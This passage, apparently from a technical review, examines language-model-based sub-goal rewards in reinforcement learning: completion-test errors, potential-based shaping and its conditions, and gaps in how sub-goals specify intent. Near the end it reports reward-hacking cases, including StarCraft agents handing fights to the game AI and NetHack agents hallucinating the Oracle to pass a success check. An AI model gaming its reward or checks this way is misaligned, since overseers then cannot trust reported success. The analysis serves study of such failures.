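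Language rewards were more useful when the agent had no other help in exploring. Without the novelty reward, agents never reached the goal from the task reward alone, but they reached it in every run with the exact language reward. Huang and colleagues also report that language rewards sped up learning in the easiest of the three rooms. The case against language rewards is therefore strongest when the tests are loose, the tasks are long, and the novelty reward already works well.

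In the 2024 paper, Huang and colleagues compared the two kinds of error. They started with a test that recognised every sub-goal correctly. In one version they removed the reward from a certain percentage of the sub-goals, and in the other they added a one-off reward of 0.1 at the same percentage of places on the map. The added rewards did more damage, which supports their view that false positives are worse. But the comparison is uneven because a map has far more places than sub-goals. 20% of the map could mean dozens of false rewards, while 20% of the sub-goals might mean one missing reward.

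They also give a theoretical reason. A reward for completing an instruction acts as an estimate of how close the agent is to success. If success pays 1 and is n steps away, the best possible value of the current state is

value = γⁿ

Suppose an agent in *Door Key* still needs 60 steps, but the test wrongly credits it with the key, as if it needed only 20. With γ = 0.99, the state is worth 0.55 but appears to be worth 0.82. The agent will tend to return to this state, although it still has to go back for the key. A missed reward makes a good state look worse than it is. Huang and colleagues show that overestimates raise the upper limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy, while underestimates leave it unchanged. This limit describes the worst case and doesn't predict how far a particular agent will fall short.

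### A stricter test

Huang and colleagues' remedy, BIMI (short for "binary mutual information"), makes the reward harder to earn in two ways. It first sets a high similarity threshold, using examples of behaviour that really does satisfy an instruction. The threshold is chosen so that a fixed share of these examples, such as 90%, will pass. Behaviour above it earns a single reward, and behaviour below it earns nothing. BIMI then reduces the reward for instructions that seem to succeed suspiciously often:

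reward = 1 − p if the similarity reaches the threshold, and 0 otherwise

Here p is the share of steps in the previous round of training on which the instruction passed the completion test. If "climb the ladder" passed on 30% of steps, its reward is now 0.7, and if it passed on 2%, its reward is 0.98.

The table gives the scores for both reward models with and without BIMI. Higher is better, but the scales differ between games.

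| Extra reward | *Montezuma's Revenge* | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM− | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R with BIMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| ELLM− with BIMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with BIMI, plus novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM− with BIMI, plus novelty | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

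Without BIMI, the language rewards usually gave worse results than no extra reward, and never better ones. BIMI helped a lot in MiniGrid and a little in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but lowered the scores in Crafter. Its threshold alone had raised the Crafter scores slightly, so its reduction of rewards for frequent successes must have caused the drop. This is probably because useful actions in Crafter, such as collecting wood, are also frequent.

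Used alone, BIMI's language reward never beat the novelty reward. Agents trained with both scored over 50% higher than with novelty alone in *Montezuma's Revenge*, about the same in MiniGrid and much lower in Crafter. So a designer who already had a good novelty reward would have clearly gained from adding the language reward in only one of the three games.

### How accurate are newer tests?

Those reward models compared lists of numbers. A large vision-language model can instead look at a recording and answer whether the agent completed the task. Most measurements of how well this works come from robotics, and the fairest ones report balanced accuracy:

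balanced accuracy = (share of successes recognised + share of failures recognised) ÷ 2

Ordinary accuracy can mislead when most of the attempts in a test are failures. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) shows this with a detector called RoboFAC-7B. Its published accuracy was 80.6%, but about 80% of the attempts in that test were failures. On a balanced sample of 60 attempts from the same source, it labelled all 30 failures as failures, along with 28 of the 30 successes. Its accuracy on that sample was therefore 53%, and guessing would score 50%. If it were used as a completion test, it would almost never reward the agent, even for successful attempts.

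FailBench contains 2,197 attempts, drawn from 14 sources, by robot arms, and most of the failures happened naturally. The best of the 13 detectors, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 77%, compared with 69% for OpenAI's older GPT-4o. Detectors did well when they only had to see which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully in its hole, none scored above 60%.

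Chen (2026) tested newer models in *RoboJev*. The "Familiar robot" column covers 268 attempts by one type of low-cost arm. The next column covers 459 attempts from laboratories and robots that were not in the robot recordings used to train Chen's own detector, RoboJev.

| Detector | Familiar robot | Other laboratories and robots |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |
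| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |

The table doesn't show which model is best, because RoboJev received ten or more images per attempt and the other two received four. It is more useful for comparing settings. The newest models are wrong about 7% to 8% of the time in a simple, consistent setting and 22% to 26% of the time on the more varied recordings. The higher error rate is close to that of the best detector in FailBench, although the two samples differ. Some of these errors may be unavoidable from video alone. Chen also had a person label 200 clips from public collections, and in 65 of them the outcome was too unclear to score.

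Several detectors tend to produce false positives. According to *Robometer* (2026), GPT-5-mini labelled most failed or poorly executed attempts as successes. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model made for robotics, gave a robot 5 out of 5 when it failed to pull out a drawer and 2 out of 5 when it succeeded.

Navasardyan and colleagues informally read some of the reasoning behind one model's errors to see how such mistakes arise. The model, Gemma 4, is an open model from Google. It often wrote that the evidence was unclear and then answered "success" anyway. In one recording, an apple fell on the way to a bowl, and the model wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl. Longer reasoning did not seem to help, since the model's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones. Cropping the video to the part that decided the outcome helped a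 little, raising Gemini 3 Flash's average by 2.3 percentage points.

When successes are rare, even a detector with decent error rates can give most of its rewards to failures. The detector in *Guardian* (2025) recognised 91% of successful attempts and 76% of failed ones on its developers' test sets. Suppose an agent early in training succeeds in 50 of 1,000 attempts. The detector would reward about 46 of the successes and 228 of the 950 failures, so five out of six rewards would be false. Once the agent succeeds half the time, about one in five rewards would be false. The detector's balanced accuracy in FailBench was 63%, so it would probably perform worse on unfamiliar robots.

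These figures also come from recordings of robots that were not learning from the detector. Chen has not yet trained a robot on RoboJev's outputs and warns that a controller could exploit its errors. For example, a robot wrongly rewarded for holding a toy above a drawer would do so more often as training went on, raising the detector's error rate even though the detector itself had not changed.

### A test that never passed

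A completion test can also miss every sub-goal the agent completes. In the *Door Key* training run whose log recorded no completed sub-goals, Hounwanou and colleagues tested completion with keyword patterns for phrases such as "pick up", "unlock the door" and "go to the goal". The language model's plans contained sub-goals such as "Move down to reach the wall", which matched none of the patterns.

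The agent worked through the plan in order, so it could not move on until the test marked the current sub-goal as complete. In all three runs of 30,000 steps, it therefore kept receiving the first sub-goal as input, whatever else it achieved. It succeeded in 9.3% of attempts towards the end of training, compared with 28.1% for an ordinary agent, but the results varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. Both agents had far too little training, since *Door Key* at this size usually takes about 500,000 steps to learn.

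Hounwanou and colleagues had switched off the extra reward for completed sub-goals to save computing time, so the agent lost no reward. With it switched on, the agent would have received none of it, and a reader of the plan would have seen understandable steps and had no reason to suspect this. One solution is to have the language model judge whether each sub-goal is complete, which avoids relying on particular words. But that requires a query at every step, which was too slow on the researchers' hardware, and it brings back the risk that the model will judge sub-goals complete when they are not.

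### Rewards that never reach the agent

A correct verdict is useful only if it affects the policy update. In *LocusRL*, Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) traced a language model's rewards through this process in Connect Four. The model, GLM, scored moves before training, and the researchers stored 9,954 of its scores in a table. During training, the agent received an extra reward only if the table contained its exact situation and move.

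The researchers checked the scores against the rules of the game, which determine, for example, whether a move creates a threat or lets the opponent win. GLM's scores had the right direction in 79.8% of cases. Of the 3,444 moves that were avoidable mistakes, 556 had positive scores, so the agent could earn reward for playing them. The researchers' first answer key also contained errors, which they found by working through every possible next move.

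Most lookups found no score, so the quality of the scores usually made no difference. The table contained the agent's situation and move for 34% of lookups when the agent was a conventional neural network, and for 43% when it was built on the language model Qwen. Some of the scores found were zero. Luan and colleagues warn against multiplying these percentages to get an overall share of useful rewards, because each refers to a different set of moves.

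The training of the Qwen agents also differed from its description. These agents learned from a teacher's moves, and training was supposed to make moves that led to poor results less likely. The logs suggest that it still pushed the agents towards those moves, only less strongly. In all 1,400 recorded updates from the larger batch of runs, the average weight on the moves was positive, between 0.25 and 1.25. Reading GLM's scores, or even checking that they were correct, would not have revealed this.

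A separate experiment used a reward based on hand-written rules, so its results are not evidence about GLM's scores. Agents trained only on the final result won 57.2% of their games. Adding the rule-based reward lowered this to 46.7%, and adding it with its sign reversed lowered it to 2.8%. The reward clearly changed what the agents learned, but it didn't help them even with the intended sign.

### Checking a test by hand

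A designer can measure both kinds of error with a modest amount of labelling. *Door Key* is a convenient example, though it doesn't need this. Suppose a vision-language model classifies video of each attempt by whether the agent picked up the key.

1. Save recordings of many attempts, and note which ones the test paid for.
2. Pick 100 paid and 100 unpaid attempts at random.
3. Have a person who can't see the payments label each recording as "picked up the key", "did not pick it up" or "can't tell".
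4. Scale the results up to the full set of attempts and calculate the error rates.

Suppose that the test paid for 2,000 of 10,000 attempts. The person finds that the agent picked up something else, or nothing, in 30 of the 100 paid recordings, and that it did pick up the key in 5 of the 100 unpaid ones. For simplicity, assume that no recording was unclear. Each paid recording stands for 20 attempts and each unpaid one for 80, which gives these estimates:

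| | Picked up the key | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test paid | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Test did not pay | 400 | 7,600 | 8,000 |

false positive rate = 600 ÷ (600 + 7,600) ≈ 7%

false negative rate = 400 ÷ (400 + 1,400) ≈ 22%

Without scaling up, the 200 labels would give rates of 24% and 7%, almost the reverse of the scaled-up rates. The designer should also check what share of the rewards were false (600 out of 2,000, or 30%), because the agent learns from the rewards it receives.

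The estimate of missed successes is rough because it depends on only five recordings. The true share of successes among unrewarded attempts could plausibly be from 2% to 11%, which would put the false negative rate between about 11% and 39%. Labelling a few hundred more unrewarded attempts would narrow these ranges. If many recordings are unclear, the designer may need a better camera angle or a sub-goal that is easier to see.

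The recordings of the errors are often more useful than the error rates. If most of the false rewards are for picking up a ball, the designer can add examples of balls to the test's instructions and measure again. Comparing a few rewards with the training log can also confirm that they reached the agent with the right size and sign.

One check at the start of training is not enough, because the agent's behaviour changes in response to the test. If the ball is usually closer than the key, the agent may learn to fetch the ball. In a later sample of 100 rewarded attempts, the agent could have fetched the ball in 80, even though nobody has changed the test or the sentence.

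## Can a wrong sub-goal change what the agent finally learns to do?

Even with a perfect completion test, a sub-goal can reward the agent for something useless. If the door in a *Door Key* level is already open, "Pick up the key" rewards the agent for fetching a key it doesn't need. Whether the agent still fetches the key after long training depends on how the sub-goal reward is calculated. A plain bonus can make fetching the key part of the best policy. Potential-based shaping can't do this if applied correctly, although it can still waste a lot of training time.

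### A detour for a key

Suppose that the agent can reach the green square in three steps if it ignores the key, or in five if it picks up the key on the second step. To keep the arithmetic short, let success pay 1 however long it takes, and let the discount factor γ be 0.9. The reward on the first step counts in full, so the returns are

direct route = 0.9² = 0.81

detour = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656

The agent should go straight to the square. Now add a bonus of 0.5 for picking up the key, once per attempt:

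detour with bonus = 0.656 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.106

The detour is now the best policy, and further training will only make the agent more likely to take it. With this bonus, even a ten-step route that includes the key (0.837) beats the three-step direct route.

The bonus for picking up the key does much less harm when the door is locked, because every successful route then includes picking it up. The bonus distorts the choice between routes only when they differ in whether, or how soon, they complete the sub-goal. A designer who tests the reward only on locked doors could easily miss the problem.

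### Why a potential cancels out

Potential-based shaping starts from a score Φ(s), called the potential, for every state s. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever scores the designer chooses. Their proof works with the equation that defines the value of an action, but adding up the extra rewards over one attempt shows the reason more directly. Over three steps, with each reward discounted to the start, they are

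step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

step 2: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

step 3: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Each step subtracts what the step before it added, so everything cancels except the two ends. For an attempt of N steps,

return with extra reward = return without it − Φ(s₀) + γᴺΦ(s_N)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does. If the potential is zero where the attempt ends, the last term disappears, so every route from the same start gains or loses the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. In a task with random events, the same holds for the averages.

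In the open-door level, let the potential be 0 without the key and 0.5 while the agent carries it, and set it to zero at the end. On the detour, the agent receives 0.45 for picking up the key, loses 0.05 on each of the next two steps and loses 0.5 on the last one. Discounted to the start, the extra rewards add up to nothing:

0.9 × 0.45 − 0.81 × 0.05 − 0.729 × 0.05 − 0.6561 × 0.5 = 0

The detour is therefore worth 0.656 again, and the direct route is worth more. The same cancellation stops an agent from collecting extra reward by going in circles, as the simulated bicycle did, because moving back lowers the potential by as much as moving forward raises it.

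The result also covers near-optimal policies. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the best one without the extra reward falls exactly 0.05 short with it. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer can assume more about the task. Other bonuses can therefore be safe in a particular task, but the designer has to show why.

### What the proof requires

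It is easy to forget to reset the potential to zero at the end of an episode, and this can change which outcome the agent prefers. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the second has no task reward and a potential of 1,000. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of zero in the preceding state, entering the first yields 109 and entering the second yields 900. In the open-door level, leaving the potential at 0.5 when the agent reaches the square raises the detour's return to 0.951, which is higher than the direct route's.

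Running out of time also ends an attempt, so the potential has to be zero then too, whatever state the agent is in. Grześ points out that this applies only to the attempt that stops in that state. Other attempts that pass through it can use its ordinary potential.

The γ in the formula must also be the discount factor the agent learns with. MiRA, the web-agent method described earlier, rewards the change in estimated progress without including γ, so its reward matches the formula only if the agent doesn't discount later rewards.

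The proof also assumes that the agent maximises its total return. In *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning*, Misra, Langford and Artzi (2017) instead used shaping with an agent that learned to maximise only the immediate reward on each step. The agent moved blocks around a simulated table according to written instructions, and its errors were 34% to 39% smaller than with common reinforcement-learning methods. But an agent like this would count the 0.45 for picking up the key and ignore the later losses. The shaping would then determine what the agent learns to do, so it has to be right.

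Finally, somebody has to keep track of completed sub-goals. The agent's state shows whether it is carrying a key, but not whether it has already visited a certain corner. Ng and colleagues met this problem in a grid world where the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. They enlarged the state to include the flags collected so far, and tried the potential

Φ = −(5 − n − 0.5) ÷ 5 × t

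where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. If t is 40, each flag raises the potential by 8. The agent keeps that credit as it moves on to the next flag.

*Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Okudo and Yamada, 2021) instead lets the potential depend on the history of the attempt, setting it to a constant multiplied by the number of sub-goals achieved so far. People named sub-goals for two navigation tasks and a robot-arm task, and agents learned faster with this potential than with the other methods tested. The proof assumes the attempt never ends, so a designer whose attempts do end still has to add the reset.

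Okudo and Yamada also tried the more obvious design, giving a high potential only to the sub-goal, and it worked poorly. In the open-door level, if only the moment of picking up the key had a potential of 0.5, the agent would gain 0.45 on that step and lose 0.5 on the next. This penalty for moving on may explain the poor results, though it would not change the best policy.

### A gap in a guarantee for language-model scores

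Hounwanou and colleagues claim the same guarantee for sub-goals proposed by a language model. The model scores how close the agent is to completing its current sub-goal g, from 0 to 1, and the potential Φ(s, g) is that score multiplied by a constant. The researchers conclude that the scores can be wrong in any state without changing the best policy, and they contrast this with systems such as Eureka, which lack the guarantee.

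The claim fails when the sub-goal changes during an attempt. In their published algorithm, each step runs as follows:

1. The agent acts while pursuing the current sub-goal g.
2. The program adds γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g) to the reward.
3. The program checks whether g is complete and, if so, moves on to the next sub-goal.

Both scores in the reward refer to the old sub-goal, because the switch comes afterwards. On the next step, both refer to the new one. The program therefore adds the old sub-goal's final score and never subtracts it. If the switch happens in state sₜ, after t steps, the amount left over is

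γᵗ × (Φ(sₜ, old sub-goal) − Φ(sₜ, new sub-goal))

Suppose that the plan for the open-door level is "Pick up the key" and then "Go to the green square". Let the potential for each sub-goal be 0 until the agent completes it and 0.5 at completion, with a reset to zero at the end of the attempt. On the direct route, the agent never completes the first sub-goal, so it receives no extra reward and its return is 0.81. On the detour, it receives 0.45 for picking up the key and loses nothing later:

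detour = 0.656 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 1.061

The agent learns to fetch the useless key, just as it would with a bonus of 0.45. Hounwanou and colleagues argue in their proof that the extra rewards cancel when summed, and that the rule for switching sub-goals makes no difference. This is correct only if the score at the end of one step is also the score at the start of the next.

Their numerical check couldn't have revealed the problem, because the sub-goal never changed. The check used a task with three states and four sets of potentials, some of them 10 to 20 times as large as the task reward. It also left a potential in the final state instead of resetting it to zero. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the reported value of the best policy is 0.71 (0.9 − 1 + 0.81), but with the reset it would have been −0.1. The best policy stayed the same in all four cases, but a potential of −3 in the final state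 and 0 elsewhere would have made it better never to finish. Their training run couldn't have revealed the problem either, because they had switched off the extra reward.

The repair is to score the next state against the sub-goal that applies there, g′:

F = γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g)

The sum then cancels again. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved a closely related result for potentials that change over time. The best policy stays the same as long as each state keeps the potential it had when the agent arrived there:

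F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t′ are the times at which the agent reached the two states. The potentials never have to converge, as Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated with random ones, so a language model may revise its plan or its scores during training. But if the program scores the same state again at the start of the next step and gets a different number, the two scores no longer cancel. To prevent this, the program should store each score and subtract that same number on the next step.

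The repaired rule protects the best policy but gives poor guidance. In the open-door level, it pays nothing for picking up the key, because by then the program is already scoring the agent on reaching the square. If the potential had risen to 0.4 as the agent approached the key, picking it up would cost the agent 0.4. Counting completed sub-goals, as Okudo and Yamada do, solves this:

Φ = c × (number of completed sub-goals + score for the current one)

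With c = 0.5, picking up the key raises the potential to 0.5 and keeps it there, as in the correct calculation above.

### What a bad sentence costs

Under a true potential, a bad sub-goal can only slow learning. Devlin and Kudenko cite an earlier proof that, for agents that store a table of estimated values, a fixed potential has the same effect as setting the initial estimates to the potentials. A useless sub-goal is then a wrong first guess, which experience can correct. This equivalence doesn't hold for potentials that change during training, though the best policy stays the same.

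Hounwanou and colleagues note that the slowdown has no upper limit. In the open-door level, the agent gets 0.45 as soon as it picks up the key, but the largest deduction comes only at the end of the attempt. Until the agent has learned to expect that deduction, picking up the key looks better than it is. If training stops too early, the agent may still fetch the key every time, and to the designer this looks the same as a reward that favours the detour.

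ELLA's bonuses leave the best policy unchanged even if the classifier that detects completed sub-goals is inaccurate, but an inaccurate classifier can still slow learning. When Mirchandani and colleagues trained the classifier on less data, agents learned as well with 2,000 examples as with 15,000, but worse with 500. With 100, the classifier was only 66% accurate and the rewards were too noisy for agents to learn normally.

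With ordinary completion bonuses, a wrong sub-goal can change the policy the agent finally learns. The agent maximises the task reward and the bonuses together, so the best policy depends on the bonus for "Pick up the key". More training, a better algorithm or a larger network would help the agent find the detour to the key. The designer has to check both that each sub-goal usually helps and that completing it is worth the bonus in every level where the agent could do so.

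### Limiting the effect of a bonus

Giving each bonus only once per attempt stops the agent from standing still with the key, but it doesn't prevent the detour. The agent in the open-door level took the detour even though it received the 0.5 bonus only once.

A small enough bonus does prevent it. The detour wins only if the bonus adds more than the two extra steps cost:

0.9 × bonus > 0.81 − 0.656

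The direct route therefore stays best as long as the bonus is below about 0.17. This limit is easy to calculate for two known routes, but in a larger task the designer may not know which detours exist.

Cancelling the bonuses on success, as ELLA and EAGER do, also prevents the detour. Cancelling a bonus of 0.5 on step 2 means subtracting 0.5 ÷ 0.9³ = 0.686 on step 5, so the detour's return is again 0.656. Carta and colleagues point out that the bonuses therefore guide the agent only while it fails, and that once it succeeds, it improves through the task reward alone.

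Mirchandani and colleagues could have cancelled the bonuses of failed attempts too without changing the best policy, but those attempts would then have earned zero total reward, and the bonuses might have stopped helping the agent explore. Because failed attempts keep their bonuses, the size of the bonuses has to be limited. In the open-door level, a bonus above 0.9 would make it better to pick up the key and never finish.

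The formula for a safe bonus divides the allowance by the number of sub-goals. Under the same time limit and task reward, EAGER's four questions would therefore allow a bonus nine times as large as ELLA's 36 simple instructions would. A shorter list is easier to read and also allows stronger guidance.

The table compares the rules for the open-door level. The direct route returns 0.81 under all of them.

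| Payment rule | Extra reward on steps 1 to 5 of the detour | Return of the detour | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra reward | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.656 | Direct |
| Bonus of 0.5, once | 0, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 1.106 | Detour |
| Bonus of 0.5, cancelled on success | 0, 0.5, 0, 0, −0.686 | 0.656 | Direct |
| Potential of 0.5, held and then reset | 0, 0.45, −0.05, −0.05, −0.5 | 0.656 | Direct |
| Potential of 0.5, held but not reset | 0, 0.45, −0.05, −0.05, −0.05 | 0.951 | Detour |
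| Rule of Hounwanou and colleagues | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 | 1.061 | Detour |

A designer can also fade the bonus out by reducing its weight λ during training:

total reward = task reward + λ × bonus, with λ falling from 1 to 0

When λ reaches zero, only the task reward is left, so the direct route is best again. But if λ falls at a steady rate, a bonus of 0.5 drops below 0.17 only about two-thirds of the way through, and until then the agent is learning the detour. By that time it may take the detour so reliably that it hardly ever tries anything else. Fading the bonus therefore works only if the agent keeps exploring and has enough training left to unlearn the detour. ELLM separates the two rewards completely by using its language reward only in pretraining.

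### Why designers still use bonuses

Despite these problems, ELLM, Motif and *Words as Beacons* all reward sub-goals without cancelling the reward. One reason is that a bonus is simpler. It needs one number per sentence and a test for completion, whereas a potential needs a score for every state, a record of completed sub-goals and a reset at the end. With a potential, the designer also has to explain why the agent loses 0.05 on every step after doing what the sentence says. Sub-goals in words are appealing partly because people can predict the reward they give, and a bonus preserves more of that predictability.

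Potential-based rewards may also speed up learning only slightly. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared them on a simulated humanoid robot with direct rewards, which most successful work in robotics uses. The speedup was marginal, though potential-based rewards were less sensitive to scaling, which should make them easier to tune. The task was walking and the rewards were numeric, so this is weak evidence about how the comparison would turn out for sub-goals in words.

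For some training methods, a potential gives no guidance. GRPO, the method for training language-model agents described earlier, compares the total rewards of several attempts at the same task. Suppose one failed attempt fetches the key and another spins on the spot. A correct potential adds the same total to both, so comparing totals doesn't distinguish them. The potential can help only if the method also uses the rewards for individual steps. A bonus for fetching the key does distinguish the two attempts, because nothing later in the attempt cancels it.

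Sometimes the designer also wants the sub-goal for its own sake. Suppose the agent should close the door behind it, which takes an extra step and doesn't help it reach the square. If the task reward is only for reaching the square, no potential can make closing the door part of the best policy, because the theorem that prevents useless sub-goals from having a lasting effect applies to this one too. The designer has to change the objective, for example by adding a bonus for "Close the door" that is large enough to outweigh the lost step and that the agent keeps when it succeeds.

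## Do the sub-goals say what the designer wants?

Even if the completion test makes no mistakes and the bonuses create no useless detours, the agent learns to do what the sentences describe, which may differ from what the designer wants. For example, the agent will close the door behind it only if the designer thinks to write a sentence about the door.

The sub-goals can fail to express what the designer wants in four ways. The examples in the table come from altered versions of *Door Key*, in which a ball may block the door or the agent may be able to kick the door down.

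| Gap | Example | What a reader of the list notices | What the training log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A needed sub-goal is missing | A ball blocks the door, and no sentence mentions moving it | Nothing, unless they picture the blocked door | The agent picks up the key but rarely unlocks the door |
| The list has a needless sub-goal | "Pick up the ball", when the ball lies in a far corner | A step with no purpose | The agent picks up the ball and takes longer |
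| The wording is ambiguous | "Go to the door" could mean stopping beside it or walking through it | Usually only the meaning they think of first | Success, under whichever meaning the test uses |
| A constraint is unstated | The designer wants the door intact, and no sentence forbids breaking it | Nothing | The agent reaches the square, often quickly |

A missing sub-goal mostly costs training time, because the agent still has to get past the ball to earn the task reward. An unstated constraint can do lasting harm. Suppose that an agent that kicks the door down reaches the square in 10 of 100 allowed steps, while one that fetches the key needs 40. Ignoring discounting, and with a bonus of 0.1 each for picking up the key and unlocking the door, the totals are

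breaking the door = 1 − 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.91

using the key = 1 − 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.2 = 0.84

The agent learns to break the door, although every sentence on the list is correct. Adding "Do not break the door" with a penalty of 0.5 would fix this, but somebody first has to notice that the sentence is missing.

### Why a missing sentence is hard to notice

Someone checking a list of sub-goals can ask whether each one helps. This check quickly rules out "Pick up the ball", but it doesn't lead anyone to ask whether the agent might break a door. To find what the list omits, the reader has to plan the task independently and compare the plan with the list, as Hounwanou and colleagues did when they wrote reference sub-goals for 20 tasks. That comparison can reveal a missing step, but it is less likely to reveal a missing constraint, because a person planning a route through a locked door thinks of the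 key and may never consider kicking the door.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers often assume an agent will approach a task roughly as a person would, so they leave out constraints that human players respect through common sense. One of the 26 cases it collects comes from Jakob Foerster, who worked on training agents to command small groups of soldiers in the strategy game *StarCraft II*. Rewards rose during training, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the games, they saw the soldiers run out of the area where the agents controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought well enough to earn the reward.

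"Defeat the other team" would have been an accurate objective for that task, and nobody would have thought to add that the agents must do the fighting themselves. The rising reward also seemed to show that training was working, so the researchers found the problem only by watching the agents' behaviour.

### Steering an agent by editing a prompt

Motif, a 2023 method, turns a language model's preferences between *NetHack* messages into a reward. To test how changing the prompt affects agents, Klissarov and colleagues started with a prompt that gave no hints about how to play, then made three versions that each added one instruction. They trained agents on the reward from each version and compared them with agents trained using the original prompt.

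| Added instruction, shortened | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer collecting gold; never prefer fighting or going down the dungeon | 106% more gold | 64% to 157% |
| Prefer going down the dungeon; never prefer fighting or collecting gold | 17% more descents | 9% to 26% |
| Prefer combat; never prefer collecting gold or going down the dungeon | 150% more kills | 140% to 161% |

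All three edits worked in the intended direction, two of them strongly. This is good evidence that someone who can't program could steer such an agent. But each figure measures only the behaviour that the prompt was meant to increase. An agent could collect twice as much gold and still get into fights that the language model was instructed not to favour.

Klissarov and colleagues also looked at which messages rose furthest in each reward's ranking. Under the combat prompt, these included "Really attack the little dog?", which the game displays when a player is about to attack a pet. Pets help the player by killing monsters, and messages about harming them ranked near the bottom under the standard prompt. The combat prompt made no exception for pets, so the resulting reward favoured attacking them.

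A reader of that prompt would have had to think of the pet dog on their own, whereas someone who listed the messages that had gained most would have seen it there immediately.

### Finding the Oracle without leaving the first level

Motif's success rate of about 30% at finding the Oracle, deep in the dungeon, was misleading. The agents, trained on both Motif's reward and the task reward, almost never went past the first level. Klissarov and colleagues found that they had learned a different procedure:

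1. Survive on the first level, often for thousands of turns, until a monster called a yellow mold appears.
2. Kill it and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations.
3. Find another monster and avoid attacking it, even if it attacks.
4. Wait while the hallucination changes the monster's appearance at random, until it looks like the Oracle.

The environment's success check only tested whether a character near the agent looked like the Oracle, so it marked the task complete and gave the full reward of 50.

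Agents trained on the task reward alone did not learn this trick. Klissarov and colleagues call the problem "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that lead to acceptable behaviour separately can lead to bad behaviour together. In their explanation, Motif's reward gave the agent new abilities, which it then used to exploit the task reward. The name somewhat understates the fault in the task reward itself, which any agent could have earned with a hallucinated Oracle. Agents trained on it alone made no real progress on the task, so they had little chance to discover the fault.

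The success check was clearly part of the problem. When the researchers changed it to reject successes during hallucination, agents trained on both rewards still sometimes reached the real Oracle, though less often than the original agents had reached a hallucinated one. Dharna and colleagues also blame the check when they retell the case. Because earlier agents had not found the exploit, they conclude that an environment that has seemed safe may have faults that only a more capable agent will uncover. They give a success rate of 40%, which is higher than the original paper's figure, but report no new experiment.

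Klissarov and colleagues then reworded Motif's prompt while keeping its meaning almost the same. They called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked the language model to comment on uncertainty, and asked it which message was more likely to show improvement towards the goal. Agents trained with the reworded prompt learned to go down the dungeon and look for the Oracle, as intended.

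This would be hard to predict from the two prompts, because neither wording mentions hallucination and asking about uncertainty has no obvious connection with eating a yellow mold. The rewording presumably changed some of the language model's choices, which changed the reward and then the behaviour the agent happened to discover. The researchers tried only one rewording, so the result doesn't show how often small changes matter this much. The same rewording made no significant difference on the task of maximising the game score, perhaps because many kinds of behaviour can earn a good score.

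The standard prompt recommends "killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs in the dungeon" and doesn't mention the Oracle, so a reader could still have seen that the extra reward was not specific to the task. A list of the highest-scoring messages would have added a few clues, since it includes killing several kinds of monster and being asked whether to eat a corpse. Both are sensible in a game where the player can starve. To see the problem, the reader would have had to connect these clues with the facts that a yellow mold causes hallucinations and that the success check ignores them. An expert player who read the code for the check might have done so, but the prompt alone gave no reason to read it.

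Each part of the reward made sense to a reader, and the problem appeared only when an agent maximised the total. The same was true of the hunger-and-thirst rewards that experts misjudged.

### Whose common sense?

In the Motif experiments, people wrote the prompt, but a language model's output determined which events counted as progress. Klissarov and colleagues observe that a new agent lacks a person's common-sense knowledge that a key might help with a locked door. A language model can supply such knowledge even if the designer doesn't write it down.

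The language model can also supply constraints. Agents trained on the game score killed their pet in 99.4% of games, because killing it earns points and stops it from taking kills that would earn the agent more. Agents trained on Motif's reward killed it in 33.4%, although this figure varied widely between training runs. The standard prompt contains nothing about pets, so the language model had apparently already learned a norm against harming them.

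The same reward gave one of its highest scores to the message "As you kick the door, it crashes open!" This is reasonable in *NetHack*, where a broken door lets the player explore further. But a designer who wanted the doors intact would get an agent rewarded for breaking them, and might never discover this by reading the prompt, because the preference appears only in the language model's judgements.

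Common sense about a task can also be wrong for a particular agent. The language model favoured messages about armour and weapons, which are useful to a human player. But on the game-score task the agents had no actions for using these objects, so the messages acted like needless sub-goals. When Klissarov and colleagues removed the rule that reduces the reward for repeated messages, agents got stuck in endless loops, pursuing things they could not do.

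When a language model writes the list of sub-goals, the designer should check it against the agent's abilities and any personal preferences that most people don't share. The list can't reflect the fact that a particular door is an antique, for example, unless someone tells the model.

### Writing down how to do the task

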